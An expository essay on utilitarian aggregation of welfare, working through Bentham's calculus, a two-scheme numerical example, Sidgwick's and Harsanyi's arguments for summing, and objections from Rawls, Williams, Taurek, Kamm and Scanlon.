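# Utilitarian calculation, human bias and the corruption of welfare sums

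## How a sum of welfare is made

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The English jurist Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) first stated the theory systematically, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it over the following century. All three took welfare to be happiness. Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and he defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, defined right conduct as whatever will produce "the greatest amount of happiness on the whole", counting everyone whose happiness the conduct affects. He distinguished this from egoism, the view that each person ought to seek his own happiness,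 and from the psychological claim that everyone in fact does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of them logically independent, so a philosopher can drop one and keep the rest. Act utilitarians, for example, ask whether each act produces the most welfare, while rule utilitarians ask which general rules would produce the most and call an act right if it follows them. William Paley, an eighteenth-century clergyman, judged bribery by rules. A single bribe might put a useful man into Parliament, but he thought the consequences of a rule permitting bribes mattered more.

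### Bentham's list

Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, began with what it means to speak of a community's interest. A community, he wrote, is a "fictitious body", and its interest is the sum of the interests of its members. To find that sum, someone must first put a value on a single pleasure or pain, and the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* lists seven things on which the value depends:

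- intensity
- duration
- certainty or uncertainty
- propinquity or remoteness, meaning how soon it comes
- fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow it
- purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow it
- extent, the number of people it reaches

For each person the act affects, the person making the calculation lists the pleasures and pains it produces at first, then the further pleasures and pains that follow from those, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. They then add up the results for everyone with more pleasure than pain, add up the results for everyone with more pain than pleasure, and take the balance of the two totals.

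Later writers named this the "felicific calculus", a term Bentham never used. He offered it as a model of the ideal calculation and did not expect anyone to work through it before every judgement. The economist Jevons adopted its first four items in *The theory of political economy*, where he set out to treat pleasure and pain as quantities.

Bentham did not write his list as a formula in that chapter, but Gustafsson (2018), in *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, reconstructs one from a later work:

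value = intensity × duration × probability × e^(−rt)

Here t is the number of years until the pleasure or pain arrives, and r is a discount rate, which shrinks a benefit more the further away it is. The formula leaves out fecundity and purity, which Bentham conceded are properties of the act and not of the feeling. The later feelings they refer to get their own entries. Adding the values for different people accounts for extent.

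### A worked example

Suppose a public body can pay for one of two schemes.

| | People who gain | Units of welfare each | When | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 3 | all within a year | 300 |
| Option B | 10 | 40 | evenly over 20 years | 400 |

B's total is higher by 100. Real figures are never so exact, and Sidgwick admitted that such precision looks absurd compared with the roughness of actual practice. He still thought people would reason better, even roughly, if they kept the strict form of the calculation in mind. The sum also rests on many assumptions that the table does not show, and each part has its own.

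The first is about who counts. The table leaves out everyone outside the two groups, which amounts to assuming that neither scheme affects anyone else, including animals and people not yet born. For Bentham the question about animals was whether they can suffer. Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, though he granted that comparing human pleasures with animal ones is even more obscure than comparing those of two people. The table also gives each gain the same welfare weight, the number by which a person's gain or loss is multiplied before it is added to the total. Classic utilitarians set every weight at one, following Bentham's formula "everybody to count for one, and nobody for more than one". Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, would want to know how well off the hundred and the ten were beforehand.

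Utilitarians disagree about what a unit of welfare measures. Hedonist utilitarians count pleasure and pain, while preference utilitarians count how far people get what they want, whether or not it pleases them. The philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined experience machine shows the difference. It gives its users a flawless illusion of friendship and success, with all the pleasure of the real thing, but someone who wants real friends does not get them. Another view measures a life against a list of goods. The units in the table could stand for any of these, but not for money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) explains, Bentham saw that each additional sum of money adds less happiness than the one before, so the same amount usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one.

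The units must also lie on a common scale. Sidgwick considered this the most basic assumption, since nobody can maximize a total whose parts have no definite ratio to one another. If one pleasure is twice as intense as another, the weaker one should count equally if it lasts twice as long. The scale also needs a zero, a neutral feeling between pleasure and pain, so that pains can be entered as negative numbers.

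Finding a common scale within one life is hard enough, and the sum also needs interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. *Jeremy Bentham* (Binmore, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with John von Neumann's method for measuring how much a person wants something. A best outcome is scored 100 and a worst 0. The person is offered a lottery ticket that yields either the best outcome or the worst, and the chance of winning is raised until they would swap the thing in question for the ticket. If they switch at 75 per cent, the thing is worth 75 to them. But the end points are arbitrary. If they were set at 32 and 212, as on a Fahrenheit thermometer, the same thing would be worth 167. Two people's scores are therefore no more comparable than the readings of two thermometers whose markings nobody has checked against each other. According to Binmore,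 Bentham knew this. He likened adding different people's utilities to adding apples to pears, and called the assumption that it can be done a "fictitious postulatum". The example of A and B depends entirely on that assumption. If a unit for the ten were only half the size of a unit for the hundred, B would be worth 200 on the hundred's scale and A would win.

Time affects the sum through both duration and delay. The table counts all 20 years of B, at 2 units a year for each person, and gives a unit in the last year the same value as one in the first. Bentham's propinquity, or nearness in time, would make later units count for less. He illustrated it with a rate of 5 per cent a year, which Gustafsson suspects he chose only because the Bank of England had long used it. At that rate B shrinks to about 253 and A, if its units arrive evenly through the year, to about 293. A overtakes B once the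 rate passes roughly 3.2 per cent. According to *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, Sidgwick held that it is reasonable to disregard nearness in time except where it reduces uncertainty, so a later benefit may count for less only because it is less likely to arrive.

Probability is therefore a separate entry in the sum. The usual method multiplies each benefit by its chance of happening, which gives its expected value. If A is certain and B has a 75 per cent chance of working and otherwise does nothing, B's expected total falls from 400 to 300 and the two options tie. Utilitarians disagree about whether expected or actual results determine what was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly, though without blame, if actual consequences are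 what count, but rightly if likely consequences are.

The last step is to add up the welfare under each option and compare the totals. The popular slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", is a poor guide here, because A helps the greater number and B produces the greater happiness. Bentham came to distrust the phrase. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* gives the example of a policy that enslaves 1 per cent of a population for the benefit of the other 99. Someone could defend this policy with the slogan while ignoring what the slaves lose, but a sum of welfare includes their misery in full.

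The sum itself also doesn't depend on how welfare is distributed. Sidgwick noticed that the utilitarian formula can't decide between options with equal sums, and he proposed equality as the tie-breaker. He also noticed that a choice can change how many people there are. A hundred people with an average of 10 units have a total of 1,000, and 150 people with an average of 8 have 1,200. A utilitarian who maximises the total prefers the larger population, while one who maximises the average prefers the smaller. Schemes A and B avoid this problem because neither adds or removes anyone, and the total and the average always give the same ranking when the population is fixed.

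Finally, an act has to be compared with something. Several scholars have read Bentham as calling any act right if it produces more pleasure than pain. On that reading, A would be right even if B were available. Gustafsson argues that Bentham compared each act with not doing it. If the public body would otherwise fund B, then funding A produces 300 instead of 400, and A is wrong. The more familiar test, from G. E. Moore, compares an act with every alternative open to the agent. When there are only two options, Moore's test agrees with the one Gustafsson attributes to Bentham.

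### Two standpoints

A reasoner who follows only the logic of the sum is impartial and gives no extra weight to their own welfare or to that of people who are near or familiar. Their answer is the same whether B is described as 40 units each or as 2 units a year for 20 years, and whether or not the report on B names the ten people. Only a change in the quantities, weights or probabilities can change the answer.

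No human being is quite like that. A person choosing between A and B has feelings about the people involved and relies on someone's description of the options. A hundred beneficiaries may sound like more good than ten, or ten people in serious need may move her more than a hundred who would each gain a little. Even if she chooses B, it may not be because 400 is more than 300.

In a passage cited in *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), Bentham equated calculation with reason and called anyone who discards it for hostile passion "an enemy to mankind". Charles Dickens satirised this faith in calculation in *Hard Times*, where Mr Gradgrind tells little Louisa to settle everything by arithmetic and "never wonder". But *Bentham on Mensuration* argues that Bentham knew lawmakers can only infer other people's pleasures and pains, and that these inferences can go wrong at many points. Even a perfectly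 impartial reasoner will get the sum wrong if the information is bad.

### Three complaints

The example distinguishes three complaints that critics of utilitarian calculation tend to conflate: that adding welfare is wrong, that people add it badly, and that the numbers they add are false.

Someone who thinks adding welfare across people is wrong can accept every figure in the table and still deny that 400 is better than 300 in any way that matters. She objects that the units belong to different people, so better data would not answer her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a worry about treating individuals as "happiness containers", and adds that a large enough crowd of happy people could make an outcome count as good even though one person in it undergoes horrific torture.

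The complaint that people add badly is about the person doing the sum. Even with correct figures, she picks A because she noticed the 100 people and not the 20 years. Sidgwick took a version of this complaint seriously. He did not doubt that people constantly compare pleasures and pains, but he saw serious objections to the idea that they could do so methodically and get reliable results. If they cannot, that is a reason to be careful about who calculates and how, but it does not refute the claim that the larger total is better.

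A reasoner who multiplies correctly and without favouritism can still choose wrongly if the numbers are false. Suppose B actually gives each of the ten people 25 units, not 40. Its total is then 250, and A was the better choice. Some false numbers come from bad measurement or from people misreporting what they feel. Sidgwick suspected a deeper problem, that no experience could positively verify the assumption that every pleasure and pain has a definite degree. If he was right, even the person who feels a pleasure cannot confirm the number assigned to it.

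Bentham wrote that any argument against the principle of utility proves at most that someone has "misapplied" it. This is a fair reply to a critic who has found a biased judge or a wrong figure, because both lead to less welfare than was available and so are faults by the principle's own standard. It does not answer a critic who accepts that one outcome contains more welfare but asks why a gain to ten people should make up for what a hundred others go without.

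## The case for adding from an impartial standpoint

The arithmetic shows that scheme B produces more welfare than scheme A, but not that anyone should choose B. A utilitarian who concludes that people should choose B must also assume that more welfare is better and that people ought to do what is best, and neither assumption is a truth of logic. Someone who accepted no claim about value could agree that the sum is correct and still have no reason to fund either scheme. Logic becomes useful once someone supplies a premise about value. Sidgwick and, in the twentieth century, the economist John Harsanyi both tried to argue for utilitarianism from premises that seem hard to reject.

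### Sidgwick's argument

Sidgwick began with a single life. A person's good on the whole consists of the goods of different moments, and he thought it self-evident that the date of a moment is no reason to care more or less about it. He then treated the universal good in the same way, as a whole whose parts are the goods of different individuals. His argument runs as follows:

1. The good of one individual matters no more than the good of another "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to result in one case than in the other.
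2. A rational being ought to aim at good in general and not just at some part of it.
3. So each person ought to give anyone else's good the same regard as their own, except where it is smaller, or where they are less sure what it is or whether they can bring it about.

Sidgwick found these principles as evident as the axiom that adding equals to equals gives equal wholes, but he thought "I ought to keep my promises" was less evident and needed a justification.

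Sidgwick also thought these principles filled a gap in Mill's proof of utilitarianism. Mill had argued that each person desires his own happiness, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. But as Sidgwick pointed out, if each person desires a different part of the general happiness, it does not follow that anybody desires the whole. Sidgwick's conclusion is about good rather than happiness, so he needed a separate argument that happiness is the only ultimate good.

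An egoist can accept that nobody's good matters more from the point of view of the universe. Shaver, in *Sidgwick's Axioms and Consequentialism*, cites the philosopher C. D. Broad's observation that the egoist need only reply that he is not the universe. The argument therefore depends on the duty to aim at good in general, and Sidgwick conceded that an egoist can decline to accept that duty. He called the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental" and could not see how to prove it irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at. He also thought it irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end, so he was left with two principles that could conflict.

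People who are not egoists have a different objection. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that Sidgwick moved between a weak and a strong reading of the duty of benevolence. On the weak reading, everyone has some reason to promote other people's good, but a promise or the duty not to harm someone can outweigh it. Most people would accept this, but it does not imply that the act with the best total is always right. The strong reading does imply that, but it also permits killing an innocent person whenever this brings slightly greater benefits to others. Sidgwick claimed that a "plain man" would unhesitatingly refuse to put his own happiness before the greater happiness of someone else. Hurka replies that Sidgwick gave no evidence for this, and that nobody could credibly claim that a plain man would approve of the killing as readily.

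Shaver defends the axioms by adopting the weak reading, on which each states a duty but not the only one. Sidgwick then needs further arguments against every other duty, and Shaver does not think those arguments wholly succeed.

Sidgwick also never explained why an impartial person should add up everyone's good. Someone could give each person's good equal regard and still prefer whichever outcome is best for the person who fares worst. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill and Sidgwick took the summing for granted, and Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it.

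### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem in 1955. It concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with the chance of each, and it has three conditions:

- Each individual's ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory.
- The social ranking, which says which prospects are better overall, obeys it too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

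Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. A ranking of prospects must cover every pair (completeness). A prospect that is no worse than a second must also be no worse than anything the second is no worse than (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of some further prospect into two others must not change which of them is better (independence). If one prospect lies between two others, some mixture of the best and the worst must be better than the middle one, and some other mixture must be worse (continuity). When a ranking obeys all four axioms, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Von Neumann's lottery-ticket method produces these numbers.

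Harsanyi proved that under these conditions the social value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

social value = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people dividing fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, which means she is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry is *s*. The social scale runs from 0, where both get coconuts, to 1, where both get bananas. V(apple, strawberry) is the social value of Ann getting an apple and Bob getting a strawberry.

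1. Compare two coin tosses. In the matched toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the opposed toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a half chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so society must be too.
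2. The social ranking obeys expected utility theory, so the value of each toss is the average of the values of its outcomes. Therefore ½V(apple, strawberry) + ½V(coconut, coconut) = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry). Since V(coconut, coconut) is 0, it follows that V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry).
3. Suppose Bob has a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and her lottery, and the choice makes no difference to Bob, so V(apple, coconut) = *a* × V(banana, coconut). Call V(banana, coconut) Ann's weight, w_A. In the same way, V(coconut, strawberry) = *s* × w_B, where w_B is V(coconut, banana).
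4. So V(apple, strawberry) = w_A*a* + w_B*s*.

If *a* is 0.6, *s* is 0.5 and both weights are 0.5, the social value is 0.55. The same reasoning extends to any number of people. Harsanyi's third condition, as he stated it in 1955, allows some weights to be zero or negative. A slightly stronger condition makes them all positive: if a prospect is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall. The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob, which Harsanyi did not state explicitly until 1992.

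The argument depends mostly on comparing the two tosses. In the matched toss, Ann and Bob either both get a coconut or both go without, while in the opposed toss exactly one of them gets a coconut. Someone who thinks equality valuable in itself may prefer the matched toss even though neither Ann nor Bob does. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject the unanimity condition. She also cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their own tastes but not about facts. If Ann and Bob both favour a gamble only because each expects to win it, at least one of them is mistaken, and their agreement is poor evidence that the gamble is good.

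### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Harsanyi had already published a simpler argument in 1953, which he restated in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams. He argued that a millionaire who prefers capitalism because it has made him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, the millionaire would have to choose between capitalism and socialism as if he had an equal chance of occupying any position in either society, and imagine each position with the tastes of the person who holds it. Someone who hates fish, for example, should not use his own disgust to judge how much a fish lover enjoys eating it.

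In a society of *n* people, the chooser has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them, so his expected utility is

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / *n*

Suppose the hundred people who would gain from scheme A and the ten who would gain from B make up the whole society. A chooser who is equally likely to be any of the 110 can expect to gain about 2.7 units from A and about 3.6 from B. If he cares only about his expected gain, he picks B. His expected gain is the average gain in utility across the society, which ranks the schemes the same way as the total because the population is fixed.

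The philosopher John Rawls used almost the same device, the "veil of ignorance", and reached a very different conclusion. His choosers do not use probabilities, and they pick the society whose worst position is best. In his chapter, Harsanyi dismisses this rule as highly irrational. Whichever of them was right, choosers who do not know who they will be arrive at a sum only if they also treat risk in a particular way. The device also turns a decision affecting many people into a gamble by one person, which anyone who believes in the separateness of persons will object to.

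### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose Ann and Bob have one banana to share, and it would give either of them one unit of utility. Giving it to Ann is worth w_A and giving it to Bob is worth w_B, and the three conditions allow either weight to be larger. Harsanyi added a fourth condition, that the social ranking should treat everyone's utility symmetrically, which makes the weights equal.

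Equal weights are only fair if a unit on Ann's scale is the same size as a unit on Bob's, but each scale came from that person's own gambles, which don't show how the units compare. Harsanyi connected the scales with what he called the similarity postulate, that it is reasonable to assume two people react to the same situation in much the same way after allowing for differences in taste, education, health and so on. He admitted that no observation could verify this. But people already rely on a similar assumption when they believe that others have feelings at all, and he thought it illogical to assume that other people enjoy a good meal while refusing to assume anything about how much. This is a reasonable answer to someone who says comparisons are meaningless, but a weaker one to someone who grants that Ann and Bob both feel pain and suspects that Ann feels it more.

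Harsanyi's proof works for any fixed group, so it does not determine who belongs in it. A town council could satisfy all his conditions while counting only its own residents. The theorem also does not cover choices that change how many people exist, and for those Harsanyi preferred the average to the total. He also replaced people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and excluded those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. These judgements about what should count need their own defence, even though a utilitarian might welcome them all.

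The best-known objection, from Sen and the economist John Weymark, is that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure welfare. They are numbers that represent how someone ranks prospects. Suppose everyone's welfare can be measured and compared, but utility turns out to be the square root of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this curve to compare two ways of dividing ten units between two people:

| | Sum of welfare | Sum of utility |
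|---|---|---|
| 5 units each | 10 | about 4.5 |
| 10 units for one, 0 for the other | 10 | about 3.2 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between these outcomes, but the sum of utilities favours the equal one. Ranking outcomes by this sum is the prioritarian view, and it satisfies every condition of the theorem. The same curve would reverse the ranking of schemes A and B. If everyone starts at zero and the curve applies to their whole gain, A scores 100 × √3, or about 173, and B scores 10 × √40, or about 63.

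The curve also describes an attitude to risk. Someone whose utility is the square root of their welfare would rather have 5 units for certain than toss a coin for 10 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the theorem therefore links the right attitude to risk with the right attitude to inequality. To reach utilitarianism, one must also accept that keeping what they have is no better for a person than a coin toss that would either double their welfare or leave them with none. The philosopher John Broome, who has done much to popularise Harsanyi's work, finds this implausible at first sight.

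Harsanyi thought his critics had misunderstood what the utilities are. He gave the example of a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. Harsanyi argued that the $1,000 must matter to the man at least a thousand times as much as the $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car, and that he isn't simply fond of gambling. Similarly, someone who risks their life to escape a government that has barred them from university gives good evidence of how much an education means to them. These examples show that risky choices reveal something about the strength of a desire, but not that the utilities are proportional to welfare, which is what Sen and Weymark doubted.

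Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in welfare to be twice as large as another, much as "twice the size" could refer to a box's height or its volume. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose a measure, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". This defense works if "welfare" had no settled scale, but Sidgwick, who weighed intensity against duration at a fixed rate, thought it had one. For anyone who agrees with him, Sen's question has a factual answer that Harsanyi's theorem does not supply.

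### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the condition that the social ranking must obey expected utility theory. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and Ann and Bob need it equally. A doctor can give it to Ann, or toss a fair coin and give it to whoever wins. Most people think the toss is better, because it gives Bob a chance.

On Harsanyi's conditions, tossing a coin for the medicine cannot be better than giving it to Ann outright. If the outcomes "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" have the same social value, *v*, then the toss is worth ½*v* + ½*v* = *v*. Giving Ann the medicine outright amounts to a toss in which she wins on both heads and tails. Replacing Ann with Bob on tails swaps one outcome for an equally good one, so by the independence axiom the toss as a whole must stay equally good.

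Harsanyi defended using these axioms in morality by arguing that judgements about society's interests should be at least as rational as people's decisions about their own interests. A person who likes two prizes equally gains nothing by flipping a coin to choose between them. But she gets a prize either way, whereas only one of Ann and Bob gets the medicine, and Diamond argued that Bob has a complaint if the doctor never considers him.

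A utilitarian can add that tossing a coin often increases welfare, because it prevents favouritism and spares the loser some resentment. In that case the outcomes are not equally good, and the theorem does not imply that they are. This explains much of the appeal of lotteries, but not all of it, since Bob might never find out how the doctor decided.

Diamond's view has a difficulty of its own. If the coin comes up heads, the doctor can give the medicine to Ann or toss again, which would give Bob another chance. To avoid tossing forever, the doctor has to say that Bob has already had his chance. That is a natural reply, but it makes the value of an outcome depend on how it came about as well as on how well off everyone is. This is incompatible with the view that only welfare matters, though people who value fairness for its own sake have no reason to reject it.

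Harsanyi also endorsed a theorem by Marcus Fleming that reaches a sum without using probabilities, so the coin toss does not affect it. Fleming assumed that when two outcomes differ only for two people, which outcome is better does not depend on how everyone else is doing. An egalitarian could deny this too, because the gap between those two people and the rest may be what worries her.

### Jim and the villagers

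Bernard Williams's best-known objection is about the person who has to act on the total. In a 1973 story, a traveller, Jim, arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. As a courtesy to his guest, the captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die.

If Jim shoots, he kills one person, and if he refuses, the captain kills twenty. A utilitarian says that Jim should shoot, because nineteen more people will live. Williams thought this was probably the right answer, but he objected that utilitarians find it obvious, as if Jim had nothing else to consider. Utilitarianism makes Jim as responsible for the deaths he fails to prevent as for one he causes. Williams thought this attacked integrity, meaning the connection between people's actions and the commitments their lives are built on. In his view, a man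 who must drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's choices change the sum has become a mere means of producing the best result.

Sen and Williams trace the problem to the information that utilitarians discard. Once utilitarians know how an act affects total utility, they have "no need to know who is doing what to whom". Williams (2009) makes a related criticism of Sidgwick in *The point of view of the universe*. He argues that Sidgwick's standpoint separates the theory that justifies a person's dispositions from the dispositions that make them who they are. When thinking as a theorist, a father who looks after his daughter out of love would have to regard that love as a useful means of increasing welfare.

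Utilitarians reply that the villagers' feelings count as well as Jim's. Before Jim picks anyone, each villager faces certain death if he refuses and a one-in-twenty chance of death if he accepts. All twenty would want him to accept, and in Williams's story they beg him to. Jim's horror at killing is a real harm and belongs in the sum. Utilitarians can also be glad that he feels it, because a man who could shoot a stranger without hesitation would be dangerous in almost any other situation.

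They also deny that anyone has to live from the point of view of the universe. It is a standard for judging what is right, and people who tried to think that way all day would probably do less good. Sidgwick held that even someone aiming at the universal good should mainly look after a limited number of people, generally those closest to them. The philosopher R. M. Hare later described an ideal reasoner free of human weaknesses, whom ordinary people should seldom try to imitate. On this view, the father should go on loving his daughter without working out what the love is worth, and Jim can be right to take the captain's offer even if he finds it unbearable.

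## Objections to adding welfare across persons

Suppose scheme A would help 200 people instead of 100, still with 3 units of welfare each. Its total rises to 600, while B, which gives ten people 40 units each, stays at 400. A utilitarian now has to fund A, even though each person B helps would gain more than thirteen times as much as anyone gains from A. If 3 units is relief from a season of hay fever and 40 is the recovery of someone's sight, many people would fund B however many people had hay fever, because they object to adding up different people's welfare.

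### The separateness of persons

The best-known objection comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued in roughly these steps:

1. A sensible person accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, as when she visits the dentist to avoid months of toothache.
2. Utilitarians extend this principle to society and accept a loss to one person for a larger gain to another.
3. The dentist's patient gets the gain herself, but in a society the loss and the gain fall in different lives.
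4. So a principle that is right for one person may be wrong for a society, and utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

This is a good criticism of Sidgwick, who reasoned from the good of a single life to the good of the universe. It does not apply to Harsanyi's theorem, which begins with the rankings of separate people. The separateness of lives counts against utilitarianism itself only if it gives a reason to reject the theory's conclusions, and critics disagree about what that reason is.

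One suggestion is that a loss needs compensation. Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that each person has only one life, and that a person used for the benefit of others gets no "overbalancing good from his sacrifice". The ten people who stay blind if the public body funds A get nothing in return, but neither do the 200 if it funds B. High earners also get no compensation for taxes that pay for other people's medicine, and Rawls's own theory requires sacrifices of that kind.

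The demand for compensation is more plausible when someone would actively harm one person to help others, as Jim would if he shot a villager. In *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, Norcross (2008) distinguishes two versions of the separateness objection. Some critics deny that adding people's welfare can show which outcome is better, a view he considers untenable. Others deny only that people may always act on the sum. Norcross replies that this second group relies on distinctions, such as the one between killing and letting die, that almost all consequentialists (philosophers who judge acts by their outcomes) reject. His reply identifies the source of the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, since most people accept those distinctions. But the choice between A and B involves no killing, so the distinctions give no reason to prefer B.

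Another reading of the objection is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. In the philosopher Peter Singer's version of the container image, it does not matter if a container breaks, so long as its contents can go into another. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims. She sees that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, and she feels as indifferent as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie is making a deep moral mistake, but he argues that a utilitarian can avoid it by valuing each person's welfare separately, instead of valuing only the total. Such a utilitarian would feel torn and would regret the death of the victim she could not save.

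Chappell's reply corrects Connie's attitude but not her choices, because a utilitarian who values all 210 people separately will still fund A, though with more regret. It therefore answers critics who find utilitarians cold, but not those who think the ten should get their sight back.

Some critics oppose any adding of welfare across persons because they think it ignores the separateness of persons. Chappell (2025) argues in *Separate people have independent value* that only people who add respect that separateness. His character Amy wants each person to flourish, so five deaths trouble her more than one. His other character, "Generic Jim", wants only the worst-off person to be as well off as possible, and he stops caring about anyone's suffering as soon as he finds someone who suffers more. Chappell asks how Jim, rather than Amy, could be the one who takes each person seriously.

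This is a strong argument against Jim, but few opponents of adding are like him. An opponent can care about each hay fever sufferer for their own sake and still think that no individual sufferer could reasonably ask a blind person to stay blind to spare them hay fever. This opponent has as many separate concerns as Amy does but disagrees with her about how they combine, and the fact that the concerns are separate does not settle that disagreement.

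Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, reviews several readings of "the separateness of persons" and concludes that none justifies rejecting aggregation. He argues in part that people's welfare can be combined without simply adding it. One of his formulas for two people takes half their total welfare and subtracts a quarter of the difference between their levels. Two people with 5 units each score 5, while a pair with 10 and 0 scores 2.5. A critic of utilitarianism who cares about how welfare is distributed could accept a formula like this.

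### Whether numbers count

The philosopher John Taurek rejected adding welfare across persons altogether. *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) describes a rescue, which Mendola (2015) summarises in *Moral Aggregation*, a review of a later book by Hirose. One person needs the whole supply of a drug to live, and five others need a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a fair coin to give all six an even chance. None of the five stands to lose more than his own life, and Taurek did not think of people as objects whose value could be totalled on each side. On his view, there is no more reason to prefer one person's death to the deaths of five million than to prefer it to the death of one other person.

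Patrick Wu's draft *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* develops a further argument that Taurek made in a posthumously published paper. Sprinting ability, unlike weight, can't be added across people. If one person runs 100 metres in 19 seconds and another in 20, it makes no sense to ask how many runners like them would equal Usain Bolt. Wu suggests that the importance of what happens to a person depends on that person's point of view, as curiosity and surprise do, and that none of these add up across people either. The analogy makes Taurek's position easier to understand, but Wu admits that people also have the opposite intuition, since a thousand deaths can seem disastrous when one does not.

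Most philosophers think Taurek should save the five, and Frances Kamm argued for this without adding welfare across people. In her argument, Ann's death would be as bad as Bob's, and it would be worse if Bob and Carl both died than if only Bob did. So it would be worse if Bob and Carl died than if only Ann did. The first premise compares one person's death with another's, and the second compares Carl's fate in two outcomes.

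Gustafsson (2021), in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, extends this reasoning to gains of different sizes. Let (4, 0, 0) mean that Ann has 4 units of welfare and Bob and Carl have none. Gustafsson's principles imply that (0, 3, 3) is better:

1. (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) are equally good, because they differ only in that Ann and Bob have swapped places.
2. Moving from (2, 2, 0) to (4, 0, 0) gives Ann 2 units and costs Bob 2. Moving from (0, 2, 2) to (2, 0, 2) does exactly the same. Since the latter pair are equally good, so are (2, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 0).
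3. (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) are equally good, because only Ann and Carl have swapped places.
4. (0, 3, 3) is better than (0, 2, 2), because Bob and Carl gain and Ann loses nothing.
5. Therefore (0, 3, 3) is better than (4, 0, 0).

For any fixed group of people, the same principles reproduce the whole utilitarian ranking, so an opponent of adding has to reject one of them. Step 2 is the obvious target, because it assumes that only the sizes of gains and losses matter, and (4, 0, 0) is much more unequal than (2, 2, 0). Gustafsson grants that egalitarians will dispute this step. Even so, his proof means that refusing to compare sums is not enough to avoid utilitarian conclusions.

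Kamm noticed that her argument also applies to trivial benefits. Suppose a doctor can save Ann or Bob, and saving Bob would leave just enough medicine to cure Carl's sore throat. Her argument implies that the doctor should save Bob, but it seems disrespectful to Ann to choose who lives on the basis of a sore throat. Kamm concluded that some benefits are too small to count when lives are at stake. Hirose thinks that curing the sore throat counts, but for less than the unfairness of denying Ann an equal chance. He thinks the benefit might outweigh that unfairness if saving Bob would cure millions of sore throats.

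### A life against many headaches

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the most widely discussed case of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. Heavy equipment has crushed his hand, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. If the interruption lowers each viewer's welfare by 1 unit and another hour of shocks lowers Jones's by 10,000, leaving him there until the match ends gives more total welfare when over 10,000 people are watching. Scanlon thought the rescuers should free Jones at once, however many people were watching.

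Scanlon's explanation was that a moral principle has to be justifiable to each person it affects, one at a time. Jones can object to a principle that leaves him in agony so that viewers can watch a football match. No viewer has an objection nearly as strong to missing fifteen minutes of it, and viewers cannot pool their objections, because no single viewer bears the combined loss.

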